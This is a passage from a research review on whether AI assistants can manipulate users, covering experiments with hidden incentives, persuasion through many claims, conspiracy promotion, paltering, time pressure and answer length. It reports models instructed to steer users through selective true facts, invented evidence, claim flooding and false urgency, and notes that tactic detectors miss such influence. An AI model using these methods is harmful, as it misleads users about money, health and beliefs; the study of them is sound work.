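Different cues may also have opposite effects. People were less likely to move toward the assistant's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on outside sources such as the news media. Adding all the cues together hides this difference. But these are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. The assistant may have used guilt mainly with users who were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped persuade them.

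Counting errors could also hide a real relationship. Another language model did the counting, and it was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of harder cases.

Shen and colleagues studied tactics in everyday advice using their PUPPET taxonomy. Under PUPPET, whether an influence is manipulation depends on how hidden it is, what weaknesses it exploits and how closely it targets the individual. Whether the manipulation is wrong depends on whose interests it serves, how vulnerable the user is and whether the user can undo the result. The 17 tactics fall into three families, which work on emotions (such as fear and flattery), attention (such as claims of scarcity) and social norms (such as appeals to authority).

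Some participants talked to assistants with one of five hidden incentives: to make users dependent on AI, put productivity before well-being, obtain personal data, sell something, or promote a view. Each incentive had a harmful version and a prosocial one. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful incentive might be to become their only confidant, and the prosocial one to help them keep their independence. Other participants talked to assistants with no hidden incentive.

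People whose assistant had a harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving toward the harmful belief (odds ratio 2.01). The average belief shift was 15.7 points, but this figure counts movement in either direction and covers all the groups, including those with no manipulation. The median change, with direction taken into account, was close to zero.

Every assistant with a hidden incentive also received tactics from the PUPPET list, so the experiment can't isolate the incentive's effect. It does show that detected tactics are a poor predictor of influence. Shen and colleagues scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief shift. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

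Language models predicted users' changes in belief better when they had the whole conversation and the user's initial rating, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual change. This shows that the conversations contain signs of influence that detectors of tactics miss, though some of those signs may just be users writing that they agree.

Together, the three studies suggest that watching for pressure is a poor defence. In most comparisons, an assistant without a list of tactics influenced people about as much as one with a list, and it may have aroused less suspicion. Users can infer very little about an assistant's objective from its being polite and never mentioning a deadline.

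### Paid participants and ordinary users

Simon doubts that AI persuasion will have as much influence in the real world as some people fear. He accepts the experimental results, but notes that the best evidence comes from studies in which researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them, and harder still to change a view they already hold.

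He cites an estimate from Zhongren Chen and colleagues that fits this argument. Including the cost of reaching people, they put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Chatbot conversations are very cheap, so most of the $48 to $75 probably goes to finding people who will take part.

This argument is stronger for political campaigns than for advice. Someone who asks an assistant which fund to buy has already given it her attention and may have no settled view. In the financial scenarios of Sabour and colleagues, participants initially rated the best option less than one point out of ten above the hidden target. Many real questions to assistants are probably like this, because people tend to ask for advice when they are undecided.

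Ordinary users may also pay less attention than paid participants. Sabour and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check and offered a bonus that depended partly on the quality of the dialogue. Akbulut and colleagues quizzed their finance participants to check that they understood the investment task. Inattention could make users easier to manipulate, since someone shopping for a fitness tracker on the bus may not notice that the recommended one is over budget. But it could also make them harder to manipulate, since they might skim the assistant's arguments or close the app after one reply. None of the three studies compared paid participants with ordinary users, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

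Other features of the experiments probably made manipulation look more effective than it would be for a careful user. Sabour and colleagues removed brand names so that participants couldn't rely on existing preferences, but this also meant they couldn't use a brand's reputation to judge a product. Akbulut and colleagues limited what participants could check by inventing the products and forbidding participants to leave the browser window. A real buyer could search for complaints about the supplier that sells only by pre-order. These restrictions make little difference for someone who never checks anything.

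The low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Participants with little at stake have less reason to resist or to check what they are told, but they also have less fear for a manipulator to exploit. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme and high-stakes harms, so they say their data may underestimate manipulation in more serious situations.

None of the three studies followed up with participants later. This matters a great deal for political opinions, since an election may be months away. It matters less for purchases and contracts, because a saver who signs up with the worse provider will pay its fees even if she later changes her mind.

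Two of the studies used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer models may be more persuasive, or more likely to refuse instructions to manipulate, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants.

Real users may also talk to the same assistant every day for years, and a single session can't show whether they would become more wary or more trusting. In Sabour and colleagues' emotional scenarios, outcomes became slightly worse from the first scenario to the third, which could mean that participants became less reluctant to take an AI's advice. The trend fell just short of statistical significance, however, and did not appear in the financial scenarios.

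## Is pressure needed, or are facts and reasons enough to mislead?

In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, most of the manipulative assistants' replies argued one side of a case without guilt, fear or false urgency. An assistant can mislead the saver with 50 a month in several ways using one-sided argument alone.

An AI assistant can mislead users by selecting true facts, such as mentioning B's lower management fee but leaving out the commission. It can also invent facts, such as that B refunds all commissions after ten years.

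The assistant can also give a plausible reason for a false conclusion. Suppose it argues that B must be cheaper in the long run because the management fee applies to everything the user has saved, including growth, while the commission only affects each payment. Both premises are true, but B's commission takes 8% of each payment and A's takes 2%, and she also loses the growth on that money. The extra 6 percentage points outweigh the 3 she saves on the management fee.

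Or the assistant can make so many claims about B's size, age, awards and past returns that she has no time to check them.

### More claims, more persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes an assistant persuasive, using 19 models and 707 political positions with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

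The researchers gave the model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the user's moral values, to draw out the user's views before arguing, or to present plenty of facts and evidence. The prompt to present facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the user's views both did worse than the basic prompt.

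Hackenburg and colleagues then used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in each conversation, 466,769 in all. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. Across all the versions of the assistant they tested, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

That 44% describes differences between versions, not the whole effect of talking to an assistant. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.3 points each would account for only 1.7 of the average shift of 9.4 points. Unless the first few claims matter much more than later ones, most of the shift came from something else, such as arguments that contain no checkable fact. The prompts also changed other things besides the number of claims. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from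 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

AI models have also relied largely on facts to persuade voters. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than traditional video adverts typically do. The researchers found that the models mostly used relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

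When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their opinions remained. Talking to GPT-4o also moved opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word persuasive message it had written.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could outdo even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive. This result fits the prediction but doesn't by itself show that the amount of information was the reason.

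### More claims, less accuracy

In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a second model with web search rated the accuracy of each claim, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate.

When prompted for facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A user therefore received roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about two at most under the other prompts.

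Training a model to persuade had a similar but smaller effect. The researchers built a second model to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, they used the reply it rated most persuasive out of at least 12 candidates. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings they had tested, conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate.

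False claims don't necessarily persuade better than true ones. A model that needs 25 facts may run out of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both political studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. They also found that telling one model to use fabricated information didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

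However, the fabrication test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The test can't show what would happen if a model invented most of its evidence.

An assistant may also spread falsehoods that nobody asked for. In all three countries, the models that Lin and colleagues studied made more inaccurate claims when they supported right-wing candidates. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

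### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political opinions have no correct answer, so a changed opinion doesn't show that anyone was misled. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories, where the answer is usually clear. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to a model instructed to argue either for or against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

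The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o, which had permission to lie, did about as well, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

The truth's one advantage in the first experiment was that it produced large changes in belief more often. Of the people who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. But participants thought the arguments for the theory were stronger and contained more new information, and they rated the model as about equally unbiased whichever side it took.

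In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for the theories, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When it argued against them, it was about as effective as before, at 11 points.

Part of this reduction came from refusals. In about 15% of conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it raised belief by roughly 7.6 points, 64% of its previous effect. By these figures, somewhat more than half of the reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from refusals. This split is approximate because the model may have refused to defend the least plausible theories.

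An effect of 7.6 points from mostly accurate claims is still substantial. Costello and colleagues attribute it to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that the user drew a false conclusion. Even without the truth instruction, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages.

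Accuracy scores like those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues therefore understate how misleading an assistant is. A fact-checker who rates claims one at a time will rate the statement that B has a lower management fee as fully accurate, even if it misleads the user.

The fourth experiment used newer models, again with permission to invent evidence, and assigned participants to them at random.

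| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 points | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 points | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 points | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 points | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations, despite its instructions. Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude made the smallest share of false claims and produced the largest average shift. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that accuracy helped, but it does show that a model doesn't need a high rate of false claims to produce a shift.

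Belief also changed more than behaviour. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. When the models were told to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Grok and Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory, the share fell by 20.8 points. People may be more careful about a claim when their reputation is at stake, and a saver choosing a fund in private doesn't have that reason to be careful.

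### Wrong answers in a paid quiz

A quiz with correct answers allows a more direct comparison between honest and dishonest persuasion. The first experiment in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) involved 1,242 Americans, who were either persuaders or quiz takers. The quiz had ten questions with two options each. Some questions were ordinary trivia. Others had an invented wrong answer, such as whether the Incas or the non-existent "Shiamesh" had no written language. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks.

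Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer to each question. The persuader was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

| Persuader | Correct answers when it argued for the right option | Correct answers when it argued for the wrong option |
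|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy more than human persuaders did when it was honest, and lowered it about twice as much as they did when it was not.

A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. On the question types used in both experiments, people followed DeepSeek to the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the human persuaders in the first experiment. When arguing for the right answer, DeepSeek had no significant advantage over humans. This comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one experiment or the other.

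The models' advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, people were about 13 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when Claude argued for it than when a human did. This lead fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and was gone by the end. The decline was concentrated in questions where the models argued for the wrong answer, and human persuaders showed no decline.

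Quiz takers seem to have become warier of Claude after noticing it argue for a wrong answer. Schoenegger and colleagues looked at people who stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. People who resist a bad argument may just be harder to persuade in general, but then a similar drop would be expected with human persuaders, and the study didn't find one.

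This learning depended on features of the quiz that may be absent when an assistant has a hidden objective. The model argued for a wrong answer about half the time, often on questions where the user already knew the right one. If an assistant were honest about everything except which fund to buy, its other answers would give the saver many reasons to trust it, and the saver would have only one chance to catch the deception.

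The experiment offers less support for the idea that writing more persuades people. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for humans. But once the researchers accounted for other features of the text, word count no longer significantly predicted whether people followed the advice. The only feature that still helped explain Claude's advantage was its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". That evidence is mixed, because DeepSeek used such words more often but was less persuasive overall.

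### Do the reasons matter?

An assistant may not need to give reasons if confidence can persuade. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants judged news headlines after an AI had labelled them true or false, with or without an explanation. An incorrect label alone made people believe false headlines more and true headlines less. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 45% for false headlines and 42% for true ones, so most of the combined effect came from the label.

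In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), giving reasons made no detectable difference to whether people followed ChatGPT's advice. Participants considered whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save five people on a track. When ChatGPT gave an argument with its advice, 70% of those advised to push the stranger thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. When it recommended pushing without giving an argument, 77% agreed. Participants also followed a moral advisor about as readily as they followed ChatGPT.

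This result is fairly strong evidence that reasons did not play a large role in that dilemma. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding an argument runs from a decrease of about 16 percentage points to an increase of 2 or 3.

Moral dilemmas may be a special case, though. Anyone can see why saving five people might justify killing one, and why it might not, so a short argument tells participants little that is new. Someone who is torn may use the advice simply to settle the matter. There are more new facts to offer about a conspiracy theory or a choice of fund. The findings are also more consistent with the political experiments than they first appear, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models without instructions to use facts still had most of the effect.

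An assistant can therefore mislead people by giving reasons or by merely sounding like an authority. Asking for reasons is still worthwhile, because a bare recommendation gives the saver nothing to check. But a convincing answer shouldn't reassure her much.

### Claims are not the same as evidence

In these experiments, people were often easier to sway when the assistant gave them more information. Checkable evidence protects users, but an assistant can keep adding claims without providing any.

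The assistant can write a claim almost instantly, but the user needs time to check it. If a check takes two minutes, 25 claims take 50 minutes, more than five times as long as the average conversation in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. In terms of the earlier model, the assistant has made checking take longer without withholding anything. An honest, thorough assistant does the same, so a long answer isn't a sign of bad intentions.

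A user could check a few claims at random instead. Suppose she picks three and always recognizes an inaccurate one. If 38% of the claims are inaccurate, as with the fact-heavy version of GPT-4o, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.62³, or 76%. With the truth-constrained model of Costello and colleagues, where 5.9% were clearly false, the chance is 1 − 0.941³, or 17%. Spot checks therefore work well against an assistant that invents facts, but poorly against one that misleads by choosing which true facts to present. They may even make matters worse, because finding three accurate claims gives her a new reason to trust the conclusion.

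Asking the assistant to confirm a claim doesn't provide evidence for it, especially as some assistants defend wrong answers when challenged. The corrections in the experiments by Costello and colleagues raise a similar problem. After the first experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory learned that the model had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. That is encouraging, but the participants didn't have to check the rebuttal either, so this kind of correction helps only if the second conversation is honest.

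Two fee schedules and a short calculation help the saver more than any number of accurate statements about B, because the saver can use them to check the conclusion itself and not just the claims supporting it. Many questions have no source like a fee schedule that would allow such a check. Someone wondering whether a government covered something up can verify every fact in the assistant's case and still not know which facts are missing.

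## Does time pressure make users easier to steer?

The saver can compare the two fee schedules in a few minutes, but this protects her only if she has the time and does it.

A user deciding whether to join a savings plan might hurry for different reasons. Enrolment may really close at noon, the assistant may falsely claim that it does, or she may just want to finish before lunch. She can't remove a real deadline, but she can expose a false one by checking the provider's website, and she can take longer if the hurry is her own choice.

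### Why a deadline could work either way

The obvious prediction is that people with less time examine advice less carefully and so accept more of it. A deadline also makes checking more costly, as in the earlier example of the £2 and £30 checks. The opposite prediction is that people in a hurry pay less attention to the advice and keep their first view.

Both predictions can follow from anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people in a hurry may stop too early. If they do, they end up close to whichever came first, the advice or their own opinion.

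People make more errors on their own when they are rushed, so it makes sense for them to rely more on a good adviser. A deadline makes people easier to manipulate only if it makes them follow wrong advice more often, and many experiments don't measure that separately from overall reliance on advice.

### When the advice comes first

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that measure how time pressure affects people's use of AI recommendations. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through rules that linked symptoms to treatments. An AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best but still effective one in 20%, and a wrong one in 20%. One group saw the recommendation along with the question, and another saw it only after giving their own answer. A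 third group got a random mixture, including some questions with no AI, and a fourth never had the AI.

The time pressure came from two timers on the screen, one for the whole session and one that counted down 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the timer turned red and participants could carry on.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Among those who saw the recommendation first, agreement with wrong or second-best advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But people kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the untimed blocks were a poor comparison. In the second experiment, 316 people had timers either throughout or not at all.

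| | Agreed with wrong or second-best advice: no timers | With timers | Accuracy: no timers | With timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | 41% | 59% | 77% | 74% |
| Own answer first | 36% | 44% | 79% | 76% |
| Mixture | 50% | 44% | 73% | 73% |
| No AI | n/a | n/a | 66% | 51% |

The 18-point rise among people who saw the recommendation first was significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29 points. The 8-point rise among those who answered first could be due to chance.

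Some of the 18 points may come from people settling for a second-best medicine that they could easily confirm would work. Swaroop and colleagues don't report how often people followed the best recommendations, so reliance on correct advice may have risen too. The timers lowered accuracy by 15 points for people with no AI, but by only 3 points for people who saw the AI's recommendation first. Relying on this AI under time pressure was therefore mostly sensible, though it wouldn't have been if someone had instructed the AI to promote the wrong medicine.

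Swaroop and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Giving them less time to form their own answer didn't consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually reduced it. This fits anchoring, since these people already had their own answer to fall back on, unlike a saver who asks the assistant before looking at the funds herself.

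### When people judge first

But answering before seeing the AI's verdict doesn't always help. Haduong and Smith (2025), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. For a third of the reviews, participants earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

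One group saw only the AI's verdict, and another also saw which words had influenced it. A third group read a short explanation in which ChatGPT, as instructed, justified the AI's verdict whether it was right or wrong.

The researchers measured how often people who started out wrong accepted a correction, and how often people who started out right resisted wrong advice. In the ChatGPT group, the time limit significantly lowered both. Resistance to wrong advice also fell in the other two groups, but not significantly.

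Haduong and Smith conclude that people under time pressure relied more on the AI, but it is more likely that they became worse at telling good advice from bad, which still makes them easier to mislead. If they had simply relied on the AI more, they would have accepted more corrections, and in the ChatGPT group they accepted fewer. The paper's accuracy figures are less trustworthy, because an appendix gives identical figures for all three groups, while the main text reports that the ChatGPT group did significantly better.

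Experts also relied more on an AI when rushed. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology professionals estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images, they had a ten-second countdown.

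The researchers scored reliance as the distance between the expert's two estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the final estimate and the AI's. An expert who first said 30%, saw the AI's estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average score rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01).

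This score combines correct and wrong advice. It also ignores direction, so an expert who moved from 30% to 20%, away from the AI's 50%, would score 0.25 instead of zero. Hurried estimates tend to be more erratic, which could raise the score even if the AI had no extra influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, partly answers this objection by estimating how much weight the final answers gave to the AI and to the expert's first estimate. The AI's weight was higher under the countdown, though the expert's own estimate still counted slightly more.

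Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 cases each. A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of a 25% threshold used in genetic testing. The overturned judgements ended up an average of 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases this difference could easily be due to chance.

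Results from the same experts give some evidence against the idea that people in a hurry cling to their first view. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) looked at cases where the expert's final estimate was wrong. The further the AI's figure was from the expert's first estimate, the further the final estimate was from the AI's figure. This tendency was slightly weaker under the countdown. However, the experts had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so those estimates may not have anchored them much.

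### What people do with extra time

A longer deadline may do little good if the assistant has already shaped how the user sees the question. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay on whether a city should accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in exchange for dropping lawsuits. They had seven documents, some more trustworthy than others. Depending on their group, they could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time, or not at all. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about how far to trust them, and lost points for mistakes such as fabrications.

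| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better than those without it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, though no difference between groups was significant. Overall, the effect of chatbot access depended significantly on the time available.

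The chatbot wasn't designed to mislead, and the researchers saw no case in testing where it misrepresented a document, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure increases reliance on wrong advice. With the extra 20 minutes, people without the chatbot produced 2.1 more arguments on average, and those who got it at the end produced 1.8 more that didn't appear in its replies. People who had it from the start produced at most 0.3 more of their own.

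Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout also remembered less of the documents than those without it. They judged the documents' trustworthiness correctly 34% of the time, compared with 44% for those without it. Both effects would help a manipulative assistant.

### Long answers use up time

A user with a real deadline also has to spend part of her time reading the assistant's replies, which adds to the time pressure even if the assistant never mentions a deadline. Suppose the saver has five minutes and reads 240 words a minute. Five replies of 150 words each take just over three minutes to read, leaving her less than two for the fee schedules.

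Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether the length of an answer affects how well people catch errors. They asked 24 participants, most of whom did analytical work, to judge 15 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 to reasoning questions. The researchers had planted a wrong conclusion in seven of the answers. The estimated chance of catching the error was 25% for the shortest third of answers, 54% for the middle third and 31% for the longest third, which ran up to 150 words. People accepted correct answers 71% to 81% of the time, whatever the length.

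The study had only seven wrong answers, two or three of each length, so the errors in the medium-length ones may have been easier to spot. Participants also had no time limit, and Friedman and colleagues note that they couldn't separate the effects of length and reading time. The results therefore don't show that long answers mislead people by using up their time. They also don't suggest that shorter answers are safer, since people caught the fewest errors in the shortest ones.

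People can take longer over an answer without checking it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people were much slower to decide when an AI's prediction came with the most persuasive type of explanation. Explanations increased reliance on the predictions, and much of the increase appeared to come from cases where the prediction was wrong.

### False urgency and self-imposed hurry

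The direct tests of manipulation described earlier don't isolate the effect of false urgency. Sabour and colleagues gave their assistant a list of eleven tactics at once, and Akbulut and colleagues told theirs to use several manipulative cues. Neither team added a false deadline to randomly chosen conversations while keeping everything else the same.

Counting how often false urgency appears in transcripts can't replace such a test, because the assistant may save this tactic, like guilt, for users who are already resisting. Suppose 40% of users who saw a false deadline chose the harmful option, compared with 60% of those who didn't. If only 20% of the first group would have chosen it without the deadline, the tactic doubled the assistant's success with them, even though the comparison might make it look useless. If the assistant instead used the tactic mostly with users who were about to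 agree, it would look more effective than it was. A count shows how often the model chose false urgency, which depends on its training and instructions.

The timer experiments offer indirect evidence. They show that people can hurry for a deadline that has no consequences, or hurry more than a deadline requires. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, both groups had the same 20 minutes and the 60-second limit was only advisory. The timers still cut the average time per question from 76 seconds to 41 among people who saw the AI's recommendation first. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, but only about 20 when they had 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

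But a countdown set by researchers is easier to believe than a chatbot's claim that an offer ends tonight. The claim could also make users suspicious, and they can often check it faster than they can check the advice. Users who believe it, though, may feel they have no time to check.

There is less evidence about people who hurry by choice. Swaroop and colleagues report that people who followed more bad advice also answered faster, but the correlations (−0.04 and −0.02) are close to zero and inconsistent with the very small p-values reported for them. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret, because people can finish faster by accepting the AI's answer.

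### Making people think first

If hurry makes people accept bad advice, slowing them down might protect them, for example by withholding the AI's advice until they have given an answer. In the second alien experiment, this helped most under time pressure. Among people with timers, those who answered first agreed with 44% of the wrong or second-best recommendations, significantly less than the 59% for those who saw the advice immediately. Answering first took 14 seconds longer per question, and accuracy was about the same.

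Answering before seeing the AI's advice may mainly help people who rely heavily on AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard questions under time pressure, heavy reliers were 70% accurate when they answered first and 55% accurate when they saw the advice first. Others did about equally well either way.

Swaroop and colleagues note that experts who have already worked out an answer may pay less attention to good advice. Ignoring advice from a manipulative assistant would help the user, but she doesn't know whether her assistant is manipulative.

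Motivating people to take more care worked less well. In another part of the hotel-review experiment, participants lost 80 cents for each wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the AI's advice. Yet those who read ChatGPT's explanations resisted wrong advice significantly less often than without the penalty. They had no way to check whether a review was genuine, so they could only use the extra time to reread the review and the explanation.

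People who think before using a chatbot also remain open to new arguments. When participants in the essay experiment had 30 minutes, those who got the chatbot at the end wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it. Eight of those who got it at the end had given only arguments against the company's offer before using it. They then added about two arguments in favour on average, and these also appeared in the chatbot's replies. This is an improvement if the chatbot is honest, but one instructed to promote the offer could have supplied the same arguments.

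Having users give their own answer before the conversation isn't enough to stop a manipulative assistant. Sabour, Akbulut, Shen and their colleagues all had participants rate the options or statements first, and assistants with hidden objectives still influenced many of them. These experiments can't show whether the assistants would have had more influence without the first rating.

### A trial that would settle the question

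None of the AI systems in this section's experiments had a hidden objective, and when they gave wrong advice, they didn't adapt it to the user's objections. A deadline could do more harm with a manipulative assistant than it did in these experiments, because the user has less time to discover what the assistant left out, but it could also limit the harm by leaving the assistant less time to persuade them.

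A trial could test whether time pressure makes users easier to steer by using two fund providers whose fees make one worse in every market, as in the experiment by Greubel and colleagues. Half the participants would talk to an assistant instructed to promote the worse provider, and half to a neutral one. In each half, some people would have three minutes and others as long as they liked. Everyone would have both fee schedules.

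Suppose that, without a deadline, 30% of people choose the worse fund with the neutral assistant and 50% with the manipulative one, and that with a deadline these figures rise to 40% and 70%. The deadline increases mistakes by 20 points with the manipulative assistant, but it also increases them by 10 points with the neutral one, so only the other 10 points reflect greater susceptibility to manipulation. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% power would take about 700 people in each of the four groups, or roughly 2,900 in total, compared with the 233 in Sabour and colleagues' study.

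A fifth group could have unlimited time and a manipulative assistant that falsely claims the offer ends in three minutes. Comparing this group with the one that has unlimited time and the same assistant without the false claim would isolate the effect of false urgency. The researchers could also record who opens the fee schedules, to see whether deadlines work by stopping people from checking. They could give some participants the schedules before the assistant's first message, to test whether people who have already compared the fees are harder to rush.

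## What happens when users have little to check advice against?

Extra time helps only if there is something to check. Sometimes no outside fact would settle the matter. For example, whether to lend money to a brother who never pays it back depends on what the user values. In other cases the user has all the facts but needs a calculation to see what they imply, as with the saver's two fee schedules. Users can also have access to the facts but lack the expertise to judge them. A patient can download the clinical trial used to support a recommended drug and not notice that it compared the drug with too low a dose of its rival.

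A calculator would be enough for the saver. The patient needs a doctor, and neither would help the person with the brother.

### No outside facts

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied everyday choices between self-interest and helping others. In their first experiment, participants read AI-written advice that the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human philosopher. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy but found both equally persuasive. In the second experiment, participants began by interacting with an AI that gave either sensible advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. The quality of this earlier advice had no effect on how persuasive they found the AI's moral advice.

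The third experiment varied the reasons given for the advice. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, while absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each reply separately and defer to it if it seems good enough.

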